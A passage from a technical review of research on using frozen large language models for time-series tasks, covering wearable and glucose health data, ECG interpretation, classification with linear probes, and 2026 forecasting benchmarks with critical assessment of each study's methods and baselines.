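The tuned scores are still less impressive than they look. The labels for slow and fast heart rates depend only on whether the average is below 60 or above 100 beats a minute. A program that divides 60,000 by the average interval between beats in milliseconds would get nearly every case right, so 88% is a poor result. The test sets also had only about 100 examples, and accuracy on atrial fibrillation went from 85% with three training examples to 75% with ten and 89% with 25. The atrial fibrillation recordings came from just 23 patients and the activity data from four people,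 so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on new patients.

### Health-LLM

Kim, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-LLM*, compared 12 LLMs on ten tasks from four public datasets.

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMData | 16 | Stress, readiness for exercise, fatigue, sleep quality | Steps, calories, resting heart rate, sleep, mood |
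| LifeSnaps | 71 | Stress resilience, sleep disorder | Sleep, activity and stress measures |
| GLOBEM | 497 | Anxiety, depression | Statistics on steps and sleep |
| AW_FB | 49 | Type of activity, calories burned | Steps and heart rate |

None of these tasks uses a raw sensor signal. In the basic prompt for readiness, the model receives 14-day averages, such as 812 steps and 487 minutes of sleep, and must return a score from 0 to 10. A second version lists the values day by day, with "NaN" for missing days, so the model receives a real but very short time series.

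The next table shows zero-shot scores on four tasks for two general LLMs and three medical ones. The "best baseline" row gives the score of the best conventional model in each column, trained on the target data. HealthAlpaca is an LLM that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on all four datasets.

| Model | Readiness (MAE) | Fatigue (accuracy) | Sleep quality (MAE) | Activity (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
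| GPT-4 | 2.22 | 72.2% | 0.73 | 22.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 1.69 | 34.0% | 0.78 | 17.7% |
| Asclepius (medical) | 1.44 | 27.3% | 0.45 | – |
| ClinicalCamel (medical) | 2.11 | 58.1% | 0.37 | 16.3% |
| Palmyra-Med (medical) | 2.11 | 43.5% | 0.44 | 29.7% |
| Best baseline | 1.31 | 61.8% | 0.47 | 32.3% |
| HealthAlpaca-13B | 1.08 | 61.2% | 0.14 | 51.0% |

GPT-4 beat every baseline on fatigue but was well behind on the other three tasks. The medical models did better on sleep quality, though none did well on every task. Giving GPT-4 three solved examples and taking a vote over several of its step-by-step answers cut its readiness error from 2.22 to 0.86, but lowered its accuracy on fatigue from 72.2% to 46.0%.

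Kim and colleagues describe zero-shot prompting as comparable to the trained baselines, but some of those baselines look faulty. Two of them were right only about 10% of the time on sleep disorders, a yes-or-no question, so reversing their answers would have given about 90%, close to HealthAlpaca's 93.9%. The "majority" baseline, which should always give the most common answer, scored exactly one half, one fifth and one seventh on the three classification tasks, as expected from random guessing. The true majority scores may be much higher.

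Adding information to the prompt generally helped. Health knowledge, such as a sentence explaining that readiness depends on activity, recent sleep and variation in heart rate, gave the largest average gain. The user's age, sex and height helped less. The day-by-day values greatly improved Palmyra-Med's results but did not help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Kim and colleagues suggest that the larger models could already process the statistics of the data. The order of the days may also matter little for these tasks, in which case an average contains most of the useful information.

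### Raw signals and code

Raw signals are usually too long to enter as text. A smartwatch that measures blood flow optically may record 20 values a second. Feli, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Agent for Physiological Data Analysis*, calculate that 16 minutes of this signal would take more than 130,000 tokens, over the 128,000-token limit of GPT-4 models.

An LLM can avoid this limit by analysing the file with code. Feli and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate heart rate this way from 621 recordings of 12 people, and its average error was 8.9 beats a minute. An agent built on the older GPT-3.5 had an average error of 2.8, because it could call a specialised signal-processing program. That program includes neural networks trained on data from other people in the same study. The LLM mainly chose and ran the program, so the better result is evidence of the program's accuracy.

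### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually as 12 traces called leads. Researchers have given ECGs to LLMs as text and as images.

*Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis with Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yu, Guo and Sano, 2023) uses text descriptions of ECGs to diagnose heart disease and sleep apnea. Software measures features of the ECG, such as the rhythm and the shape of the waves, and describes them in words. A search then finds relevant medical knowledge, and the LLM uses both to make a diagnosis. *ALFRED* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrieval alone may not be reliable enough and adds knowledge selected by experts. In such a system, the LLM never receives the ECG trace itself, so it cannot notice an abnormality that the software did not measure.

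The highest published scores come from systems that combine a language model with other trained components. *Exploring RAG-driven Multimodal LLMs for Explainable ECG Interpretation* reports an AUC of 0.940 for GPT-4 with retrieval, on five broad diagnostic categories. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The system includes an ECG encoder pretrained on a large collection of ECGs, which may account for much of the result.

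In ECG research, "zero-shot" can also describe a model trained on ECGs paired with text and then tested without labelled examples from the target dataset, as in *Zero-Shot ECG Classification with Multimodal Learning and Test-time Clinical Knowledge Enhancement*. That model's average AUC across six datasets was 0.752, about three points higher than that of classifiers trained on features from other pretrained ECG models with a tenth of the labelled data. An LLM supplied descriptions of the diseases, but the trained ECG model did the classification, so neither score measures how well a frozen LLM can classify ECG features written as text.

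Results from images are much worse. In *CardioBench* (2026), LLMs scored lowest on ECG interpretation, with an average of 17.25 and a best score of 20.15. On other images of the heart and blood vessels, they scored between 35.19 and 51.68. Reading an ECG requires measuring small intervals and comparing wave shapes across the leads, so a general impression of the picture is not enough. *CardioBench* concludes that general LLMs are not reliable substitutes for validated ECG algorithms or expert readers.

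### Warnings of high and low blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes often wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes. In *It's All in the Way You Say It*, Apicella, Arpaia and colleagues (2026) gave an hour of these readings to four frozen LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to predict whether glucose would rise above 180 mg/dL or fall below 70 mg/dL in the next 30, 60 or 90 minutes. The data came from 11 patients in the public OhioT1DM dataset and covered the hours after meals.

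Apicella and colleagues wrote the information either as raw readings, as a list of statistics or as sentences containing the same statistics. They also tried adding information about insulin, meals and exercise to the last two. For comparison, they trained four conventional models separately on each patient's data. The table gives the best Matthews correlation coefficient for each approach (higher is better).

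| Minutes ahead | High glucose, trained model | High glucose, zero-shot LLM | Low glucose, trained model | Low glucose, zero-shot LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.570 | 0.485 | 0.383 | 0.507 |
| 60 | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.345 | 0.456 |
| 90 | 0.455 | 0.375 | 0.366 | 0.452 |

The trained models predicted high glucose better, but the LLMs predicted low glucose better. One plausible reason is that low readings are rare, so a model trained on a single patient has few to learn from, while an LLM can use general knowledge about what a low and falling reading means.

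However, these are the best test scores from 20 combinations of LLM and prompt format, compared with 12 combinations for the trained models. The larger number of attempts favours the LLMs, especially because their scores varied widely. The prompt that gave Gemma 2 its 0.507 gave Mistral and Qwen 2.5 scores of about zero, and Llama 3.1 gave the same answer for every case. A patient would have no safe way to know in advance which combination would work.

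The LLMs were also worse at predicting actual glucose values. For the highest reading in the next 30 minutes, the best zero-shot LLM had a root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 23.6 mg/dL, compared with 18.5 for a neural network trained on each patient. For the next 90 minutes, the errors were 52.7 for the LLM and 37.6 for the network.

*LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment in Type 2 Diabetes with Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports that small LLMs, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, often explained glucose levels instead of predicting them. When given three solved examples, they mostly repeated the same trend.

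### Glucose forecasts from a current model

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *GlucoAgent* with a current LLM, Claude Opus 5. They fixed the model, prompt and settings before scoring the test data, and tested every method on the same 1,903 cases. The cases came from nine people, three each with normal blood sugar, prediabetes and diabetes. For each case, the methods forecast glucose 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes ahead.

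Claude wrote Python programs to analyse the readings, read the results and then submitted its forecast, whereas in LLMTime the model continues a series as text. A typical forecast took seven programs and about three minutes. In one case, the person had logged a meal three minutes earlier, too recently to show up in the glucose readings. Claude searched the person's 12 recorded meals, picked out five lunches and dinners with more than 50 grams of carbohydrate, and based its forecast on how glucose had responded to them.

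Nobody had trained the system on the target dataset, and Claude's parameters never changed. But some of its programs fitted small statistical models to the person's own history, so the system's accuracy does not come only from training on text.

The table gives the RMSE in mg/dL, averaged over the four horizons. Repeating the last reading had an RMSE of 30.6.

| Information available | Claude with code | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
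|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12 hours of glucose | 27.5 | 27.7 | 26.1 |
| Full glucose history | 24.0 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Full history, meals, heart rate and activity | 22.5 | 23.5 | – |

With glucose alone, Claude was about as accurate as Chronos-2, while TimesFM-2.5 was clearly better with the short history. The extra information reduced Claude's error by 1.4 mg/dL and Chronos-2's by 0.3. Most of Claude's gain came after meals, when its error on hour-ahead forecasts fell from 31.0 to 26.5, while Chronos-2's fell from 31.9 to 31.1. Claude also had a profile of each person's age, weight and laboratory results, which is not listed among Chronos-2's inputs.

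Claude Opus 5's lead over Chronos-2 depends on the model, its reasoning setting and its ability to run code. Chronos-2 had an RMSE of 23.5. With the same information as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol had an RMSE of 23.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.1 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 27.7. At a lower reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 had 24.3. Sun and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 when it could look up data and meal photographs but not run code. Its error was 1.7 mg/dL higher than with code, and also higher than Chronos-2's.

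With only nine people in the sample, one or two could have produced much of a 1 mg/dL lead. A second test had far more cases, 8,646 from nine public datasets, but used only 12 hours of glucose data and a 30-minute forecast horizon. Claude had the lowest error on five datasets and the second lowest on two.

These results make Claude a serious competitor to TSFMs, but they do not show that it is ready to guide treatment. An average error of 22.5 mg/dL is large when the threshold for low glucose is 70 mg/dL. The average also does not show how many dangerous lows a system would miss, which matters most for an alarm or for an insulin pump that adjusts its dose automatically.

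### Whether the models had seen the data

Most of the datasets in these studies are public, so the LLMs may have seen them in training. Apicella and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for OhioT1DM. Sun and colleagues blocked Claude's internet access and removed all data recorded after each forecast began, but these controls do not affect what the model had already learned in training. Their files containing meal and activity data also included each participant's number from the original study, which could in principle help a model recognise the record.

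There is little sign that memorization of the test data had a large effect. Claude was only about as accurate as the TSFMs on the glucose-only files, which left out the participant's number, whereas a model that had memorized the readings should have been far more accurate. Contamination also cannot explain a poor score, such as PaLM's 50% on public heart recordings. PaLM's zero-shot accuracy was similarly low on the same study's private Fitbit data, at 60% for stress and 48% for depression. Still, a test on newly collected patient data would be more convincing.

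### Epidemics

There is much less evidence on whether frozen LLMs can forecast epidemics. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari and Fox, 2026) compared several types of model, including LLM-based ones, on US influenza data one to four weeks ahead. Transformers that work directly with numbers gave reliable forecasts. Pretraining helped most at the longer horizons, especially when the data came from processes similar to influenza, which suggests that relevant numerical data matter more than general training.

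In *EpiLLM*, Gong, Zheng and Gu (2025) report significantly better COVID-19 forecasts than existing methods produce. But they adapted their LLM to data on infections and people's movements rather than keeping it frozen.

Look-ahead bias is also a problem for tests on past epidemics, because news reports and government websites published the case counts and described how each wave ended. A live test on the current influenza season would avoid it.

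## Classifying time series from prompts, plots and internal representations

Frozen LLMs have mostly done badly when prompted to label a time series. Their clearest success is recognising a few everyday activities, such as walking and sleeping, from motion data. A simple classifier trained on an LLM's internal activations does far better than the LLM's own answers. But when the series is written as digits, such a classifier does about as well on activations from a network with random weights. Most other good results depended on labelled examples or on training with sensor data.

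### Linking a shape to a name

Repeating part of a series often gives a good forecast, but it can't classify the series, because the series doesn't contain the label. Suppose a prompt lists a day of traffic counts and asks whether there was an accident. The model has to detect that the count fell from 500 to 90 at eight o'clock, use the fact that an accident can block a road, and infer that an accident explains the drop better than a faulty sensor would. If the labels are only "class 1" and "class 2" and the prompt has no solved examples, the model can only guess.

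Ordinary text is of limited help with this. A textbook may explain that muscle disease makes a muscle's electrical signals smaller, but it is unlikely to print 1,500 values of such a signal.

Models trained on sensor data paired with text learn the link between the two directly. *SensorLM* (2025) describes one that turns a recording and each candidate label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the recording's. *SetCon* (2026), which trains a similar model for motion sensors, found that the training captions had to name activities, as the labels do, as well as describe how the body moved.

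### Choosing the right description

*Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (Merrill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs can tell what produced a series. GPT-4 invented about 8,700 scenarios, such as an employee's daily productivity over a year, and wrote a program for each to generate a matching series. The tested model received only the values, in LLMTime's format, and chose among the true caption and three captions from other scenarios.

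Random guessing would score 25%. Two LLaMA models scored 27% and 28%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 33.5%. Ten people with data science experience scored 66.1% on a sample of 500 questions, using plots without axis labels. The series therefore contained useful information that the LLMs missed, although some captions were evidently hard for anyone to match.

Merrill and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the series with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 answered 92.3% of the questions about a single series correctly when given the series and 92.6% without it, so it could usually find the right option from general knowledge alone.

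Questions comparing two series were harder. GPT-4 scored 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without them, while people scored 67.0%. Because GPT-4 had generated the questions, it may have recognised its own style of correct answer. Merrill and colleagues tested this on 144 questions by adding a wrong option that resembled the right one but had different numbers. GPT-4's score fell to 28.4%, with or without the series, while people still scored 61.7%.

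### Recognising activities from motion data

Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024) reached a much more positive conclusion in *HARGPT*. They gave GPT-4 raw motion-sensor data, reduced to ten readings per second, and asked what the person was doing. The Capture24 data came from wristwatches and were labelled as sleep, walking, cycling or sit-stand. The HHAR data came from phones worn at the waist, and the model had to distinguish walking upstairs from walking downstairs.

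The prompt described GPT-4 as an expert in analysing such data. It also included the device, its position on the body, the sampling rate, a list of the possible activities and an instruction to analyse the data step by step. The table gives the average F1 on people left out of the trained models' training data.

| Method | Four activities | Up or down stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.555 | 0.325 |
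| Support vector machine | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| DCNN (neural network) | 0.588 | 0.385 |
| LIMU-LSTM (neural network) | 0.585 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 0.465 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.795 | 0.790 |

The labels probably explain much of the difference from Merrill and colleagues' results. The signal is almost flat during sleep and periodic during walking, and it changes suddenly when someone moves between sitting and standing. GPT-4 could predict these patterns from the activity labels. It is harder to predict the shape of a series from a caption about productivity or freezer temperature, especially without units or dates, which Merrill and colleagues deliberately left out.

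Step-by-step reasoning also made a large difference. With direct answers, GPT-4 was barely better than guessing on the stairs.

GPT-4's lead over the trained models is less informative. DCNN scored 0.980 on the stairs for familiar people and 0.385 for new ones, so it had learned the habits of individuals. HHAR includes only nine people, and about two of them were in the unseen test group. On Capture24, none of the trained models scored above 0.62 even on familiar people, which suggests they were weak baselines. Still, GPT-4's F1 of almost 0.8 is far above chance, whatever the trained models scored. Ji and colleagues don't report how many recordings they tested, so we can't tell how uncertain these scores are.

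Later studies have not found the same ability in LLMs generally. *SensorLM* reports that general LLMs were close to random at classifying activities from wearable data, in tests that included a choice among 20 activities. In the study by Schumacher and colleagues described below, three smaller LLMs chose among six activities, including walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Even with step-by-step reasoning, their F1 was between 0.13 and 0.23.

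Giving an LLM calculated features of the signal can make its classifications more accurate. In *SensingAgents*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned separate LLM agents to sensors on the arm, wrist, belt and pocket. The agents could call programs that measure, for example, the average speed of rotation or the dominant frequency. Other agents then argued over conflicting evidence before a final one chose the activity. Accuracy was 79.5% with the programs and 60.7% without them. Zheng and colleagues call this zero-shot, but people designed the programs using knowledge of how such measurements differ between activities, so the system didn't rely on the LLM's training alone.

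### What a linear probe can read

An LLM might detect a pattern internally but fail to name it. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, investigated this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. If h is the vector of activations at the last token of the prompt, the probe calculates

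score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

for each label k and chooses the label with the highest score. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w_k and b_k, while the LLM stays unchanged. Schumacher and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of the LLM.

They used six datasets:

| Dataset | What it records | Labels | Values per channel | Training / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | A computer's electricity use over 24 hours | 2 | 720 | 250 / 250 |
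| EMG | Electrical responses of muscles | 3 | 1,500 | 267 / 47 |
| HAD | Human motion, six channels | 12 | 128 | 34,779 / 7,929 |
| HAR | Human motion, three channels | 6 | 206 | 7,352 / 2,947 |
| RWC | Underwater sound, with or without whale calls | 2 | 4,000 | 25,499 / 4,501 |
| TEE | Lightning and similar events seen by satellite | 7 | 319 | 70 / 73 |

The three main models were Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion), all of which accept images. The models received each series as digits, a plot or both. The prompt contained a multiple-choice question, hints (for example, that laptops usually use less power than desktops) and an instruction not to explain the answer.

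When the models were given both digits and plots, their own answers had an average F1 of 0.150 for Llama, 0.242 for Qwen and 0.261 for Mistral. Picking labels at random would have scored 0.296. The models did worse partly because F1 heavily penalises a model that keeps giving the same answer. On the lightning data, for example, Llama's score of 0.036 was exactly what it would have got by always naming the most common event.

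The probes scored 0.611 for Llama, 0.649 for Mistral and 0.672 for Qwen. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that LLMs represent much more information about a series than their answers show.

#### The network with random weights

Schumacher and colleagues also trained probes on an untrained copy of Llama with random weights. When the input combined digits and plots, these probes had an average F1 of 0.583. This is 0.433 higher than the F1 of Llama's own answers, compared with 0.461 higher for probes on the trained Llama.

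This greatly weakens the claim that pretraining supplies the information. The digits in the prompt already contain whatever distinguishes the labels. A random network scrambles them, but different series still produce different activations, and a probe with thousands of labelled examples can learn to separate them. A high probe score therefore shows that the activations retain the information, but not that the LLM recognised it. Some forecasting systems performed as well with random weights as with pretrained ones, which raises a similar doubt.

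The table shows results for digits and plots separately. Its averages are recalculated from the six published scores for each combination, because a few of the averages printed in the paper don't match those scores.

| Model | Answer, digits | Answer, plot | Probe, digits | Probe, plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
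| Llama with random weights | – | – | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Given only digits, pretrained Llama did no better than a copy with random weights, scoring slightly higher on four datasets and lower on the other two. Neither model scored consistently higher across layers. Qwen did better, especially on the six activities of HAR (0.764 against the random network's 0.583), but it is a larger model with a different design, and no random copy of it was tested. Results for two text-only LLMs were mixed, with Gemma 2 scoring 0.596 and GPT-oss only 0.466.

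Pretraining seems to matter more when the model also has a plot. With both inputs, Llama beat its random copy on five of the six datasets, including 0.723 against 0.592 on HAR. On the sixth, the lightning data, Llama scored 0.223 and the random copy 0.436, but that dataset has only 73 test examples.

#### Plots alone

With plots alone, the random network's average fell to 0.17, while pretrained Llama reached 0.69. This gap appears to be strong evidence that training on images matters, but it is little evidence about whether training on text helps with numbers.

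The random network's result is also suspicious because its score on all six datasets was identical to that of always choosing the most common label. Its activations therefore seem to have carried no usable information about the plots. Llama 3.2 passes image information to its text layers through adjustable gates, which may have been closed in the random copy. Every plot would then have produced the same activations, and the comparison would show only that the images never reached the layers being probed. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single random model and that more would strengthen their conclusions. A random copy of a model that handles images differently would be especially useful.

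#### Whether better prompts help

Small changes to the prompts did not close the gap. Schumacher and colleagues had another LLM reword each prompt in ten ways, and the best version beat the worst by an average of 0.088 in F1. On the muscle data written as digits, F1 ranged from 0.167 to 0.395. In a smaller test, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's average from 0.174 to 0.220 but lowered Mistral's from 0.340 to 0.296. Adding two solved examples per label slightly lowered the scores of all three models.

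There are also better choices than a probe on an LLM for someone who has labelled data. On the same datasets, the time-series models MOMENT and TS2Vec averaged 0.758 and 0.761, and Attend, a network designed for motion sensors, averaged 0.791.

### Digits or plots

A plot takes up the same space however long the series is, and it shows the overall shape at once. Writing the series as digits keeps the exact values, but the text can become extremely long.

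Studies disagree on how much plots help. In Merrill and colleagues' caption test, GPT-4 scored about 34% with plots, almost the same as with digits. LLaVA, an open model that reads images, scored 24.3%. Training part of LLaVA on seven of the ten subject areas raised its score only to 26.1% on the other three. By contrast, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning for Time Series Classification* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Haoxin Liu and colleagues in which step-by-step prompts with numbers did no better than guessing, while plots improved the results.

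In Schumacher and colleagues' study, Mistral and Qwen were more accurate with plots than with digits, but mostly on the muscle data, where Mistral's F1 was 0.663 with plots and 0.280 with digits. On the 12 activities of HAD, every model stayed below 0.06 with either input. Plots also gave steadier results when the prompt changed, though this isn't always a good sign. In the rewording test, the score for plots of the muscle data was 0.167 with all ten prompts, which is what a model gets by always choosing the same label.

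Giving the models both digits and plots didn't reliably improve their answers. Mistral and Qwen both did worse with the two together than with plots alone. A plot is probably the better first choice for a long series with a distinctive shape, although LLMs have done badly at reading electrocardiograms as images. A task that depends on small numerical differences may need the digits.

### Retrieving labelled examples

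Sui, Xu and Hu (2025), in *Training-Free Time Series Classification via In-Context Reasoning with LLM Agents*, propose FETA, which gives an LLM similar examples to compare with the new series. It works in four steps:

1. **Choose channels.** FETA uses the labelled training set to find the channels that best separate the labels.
2. **Find neighbours.** For each chosen channel, it retrieves the most similar training series. It measures similarity with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of a series so that similar shapes line up.
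3. **Compare.** The LLM receives the new series and its labelled neighbours, then returns a label and a confidence from 0 to 1.
4. **Combine.** If the channels disagree, FETA adds up the confidence behind each label. Two votes for "walking" at 0.5 and 0.7 would beat one vote for "standing" at 0.9.

FETA is training-free because no model's parameters change, but it isn't zero-shot, since it uses the target dataset's labels to choose channels and puts labelled examples in the prompt. TIC-FM, Fang and colleagues' classifier, also needs labelled examples from each new dataset, even when pretrained only on artificial data.

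FETA averaged 47.3% accuracy with the LLM Qwen3 and 46.6% with DeepSeek-R1 on nine datasets from the UEA archive, a standard collection of classification tasks. DeepSeek-R1 without FETA scored 32.5%, slightly below the 33.7% expected from uniform guessing. MERIT, the most accurate of the trained methods in the comparison, scored 44.4%.

FETA's lead over the trained methods depends on three doubtful datasets. Two have only 15 test cases each, so a single case changes accuracy by 6.7 points. On the third, ERing, all ten comparison methods scored exactly 13.3%, below chance for six labels. Zhou and colleagues used only one of ERing's four channels but report 72.6% for MOMENT and 55.6% for DeepSeek-R1 with a step-by-step prompt. On the other six datasets, FETA with Qwen3 averages 50.5%, compared with 51.1% for MERIT and 52.3% for WEASEL+MUSE, an older method that looks for characteristic patterns.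 FETA is therefore about as accurate as these trained methods on those six datasets, a good result for a system that needs no training.

The LLM's contribution is less clear. It is prompted to favour the label that most of the neighbours share, and to report a confidence of 0.9 if they all agree. When Sui and colleagues left the LLM out and copied the nearest neighbour's label, average accuracy on three datasets fell from 41.2% to 31.5%, but this was a difference of one correct classification out of 15, three out of 15 and seven out of 270.

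ReasonTSC, a system by Zhou and colleagues, gives the LLM labelled examples and a trained classifier's predictions. On 15 datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 49.3% accuracy with a plain step-by-step prompt and 69.1% with ReasonTSC. The classifier, MOMENT, scored 64.4% alone. With GPT-4o mini in place of DeepSeek-R1, ReasonTSC scored 65.8%, so nearly all of that accuracy could have come from MOMENT. The prompt also includes three examples from the test set with their true labels, which gives ReasonTSC a small unfair advantage.

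### Tests of newer models

Published tests of the strongest 2026 models on plain time-series classification are hard to find. The closest is a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (October 2026), in *MMTA*. It includes GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller, cheaper models, and it combines time series with text and with videos or images.

In one task, a model receives a robot's movements as numbers, a video from the robot's viewpoint and a description of the job, and must classify the main problem as a pause, a meaningless operation, a fall or something else. GPT-5 mini scored 0.116 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.126 on F1 multiplied by the share of usable answers. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples, using features from the time-series foundation model Chronos-2, scored above 0.9. The measurements therefore contained the information needed, but the LLMs could not use it without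 examples.

Length may be part of the problem, since a typical robot recording written as text took about 167,000 tokens in one of the tested models. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 722 tokens with a trained encoder. But text can work well for shorter series if the model has labelled data to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM to identify why a driver was braking, it did 11% better with the numbers as text than with the encoder, probably because the labels depended on exact values.

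Gemini 3 Flash did better at recognising 40 human activities, scoring 0.463. However, it also had a video of the person's moving skeleton, so this result doesn't show that it could recognise the activities from the sensor readings alone.

A current LLM that can write and run code might do much better, as Claude did with glucose forecasts. It could calculate a signal's frequency or variability instead of estimating them from a list of digits. Zheng and colleagues found that LLM-written programs for motion data were often faulty or never finished, so they supplied tested ones. It is unclear whether the strongest current models still have this problem. The best evidence so far for zero-shot classification with a frozen LLM covers only a few familiar activities, and reliable results on less familiar signals have needed labels.

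## Frontier models of 2026 with and without information about the future

Two leading LLMs from mid-2026 forecast less accurately than time-series foundation models (TSFMs) when given only past values. They improved greatly when the prompt described what would happen next, and LLMs beat every TSFM tested on simulated events with known causes. Most of that advantage disappeared with ordinary event text, and the best results came from combining an LLM with a TSFM.

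### Forecasts from the history alone

Salesforce's GIFT-Eval-CTX benchmark has 10,000 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as road traffic, electricity use, solar power and server load. In the history-only test, the prompt contains only the past values and the number of values to forecast, with no dates or hint of what the series measures.

Liu and colleagues ran leading TSFMs on candidate cases and kept only those where every TSFM had an MAE of at least 10% of the range of the future values. For instance, if tomorrow's traffic runs from 20 to 520 vehicles, each TSFM has to be off by at least 50 on average. The table gives the MASE relative to seasonal naive, so lower is better.

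| Method | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| Toto-2 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

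The selection should have favoured the LLMs, because it removed the cases that TSFMs forecast well but not those that LLMs forecast well. Some of these public datasets may also have been in the LLMs' training data. The LLMs still did worse than all four TSFMs at every horizon.

Some of the loss at longer horizons may come from miscounting. When asked for 480 or more values, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values in about 40% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 1% to 2%. Liu and colleagues cut off surplus values and padded answers that were too short. A model that miscounts may also put values at the wrong point in the daily cycle, which would add to the error. But miscounting can't explain the results at short horizons, where nearly every answer had the right length and GPT-5.6 Sol's error was still 11% to 15% higher than the TSFMs'.

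Both LLMs ran at medium reasoning effort and could not run code. Claude Opus 5, a later model that could run code, roughly matched Chronos-2 on blood glucose, so systems built on LLMs can score higher than these two did.

### A description taken from the real future

In the benchmark's other condition, the prompt also includes a structured description of the future values. Suppose the road sensor's past counts range from 20 to 620 vehicles, and the model must forecast 48 hours from midnight. On the first morning, a burst pipe will partly block the road. A description in the benchmark's format might contain the following (the case is invented):

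| Part | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Trend | Flat, duration 1 | No overall rise or fall |
| Macro | Seasonality | Period 24, follows history | The usual daily cycle |
| Macro | Level range | 0 to 90 | Counts will run from 20 to 560 |
| Micro | Type | Excursion, sustained, down | A drop that lasts a while, then ends |
| Micro | Start and end | 6 and 11 | From 6:00 to 11:00 on the first day |
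| Micro | Intensity | 10 | The lowest count in that period will be 80 |

The levels use a scale on which 0 is the lowest past value and 100 the highest, so 10 means 20 + 0.10 × 600 = 80 vehicles. The description gives the pipe's effect on the counts, including the exact minimum and maximum of the actual future values, but doesn't mention the pipe itself.

LLM agents that could see the actual future values wrote these descriptions. One agent described the whole horizon. A second looked for periods in which an average of TSFM forecasts had been badly wrong and described what happened in them. Ordinary code checked its proposals and calculated the numbers. A third agent examined the raw series before seeing the proposals, then accepted, corrected or rejected them. Half of the cases have one or two local effects, and none has more than 15.

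With the full description, GPT-5.6 Sol's relative MASE fell from 0.953 to 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.109 to 0.781. The useful comparison is between each LLM's scores with and without the description. Comparing the LLMs' scores with the TSFMs' would be unfair, because the TSFMs received no description and the local effects point to the places where TSFMs went wrong.

When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the Macro part, which gives the true trend, cycle and range, it scored 0.780. TimesFM-3 achieved the same score from the history alone, which shows how weak GPT-5.6 Sol's history-only forecasts were. The Micro part alone helped more, lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 0.650.

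Some effects were much easier to use than others. The Micro part cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0.890 to 0.294 on cases with a lasting shift to a new level, and from 0.930 to 0.642 on cases with temporary excursions. The score fell only slightly on cases with a change in the seasonal pattern, from 0.975 to 0.914, and rose from 1.070 to 1.119 at the longest horizons. Moving a block of values up or down takes a single adjustment, whereas changing a cycle means adjusting every later repetition consistently.

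GIFT-Eval-CTX therefore tests whether a model can turn correct statements about the future into numbers. It doesn't test whether the model can find that information, recognise a false report or work out the size of an effect. A traffic manager may know that a road will close tomorrow, but not that the traffic count will fall to a low of 80. Liu and colleagues leave out these earlier steps on purpose because they believe that experts and frontier LLMs can handle them, but the benchmark provides no evidence for or against that belief.

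#### Editing a TSFM's forecast

MoiraiAgent scored best, at 0.497. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol the same descriptions, the TSFM Moirai-2 and a tool for running code, and works in three steps:

1. Call Moirai-2 for a forecast, which always has the right length.
2. Write code that changes the forecast to fit the description, for example by lowering the values between steps 6 and 11 until the smallest is 80.
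3. Check the new values against the description.

The agent's error was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol writing the numbers itself, by 5% at short horizons, 14% at medium ones and 23% at long ones. The agent also followed instructions more exactly. In 93% of its forecasts, all the local effects in the case came within five points of their stated intensity, compared with 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8.

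The edits can look crude. In one server series, the agent replaced the natural ups and downs of two excursions with flat plateaus. In an air-quality series, it drew the recovery from a dip as an almost straight line. MASE improved in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a forecast looks realistic.

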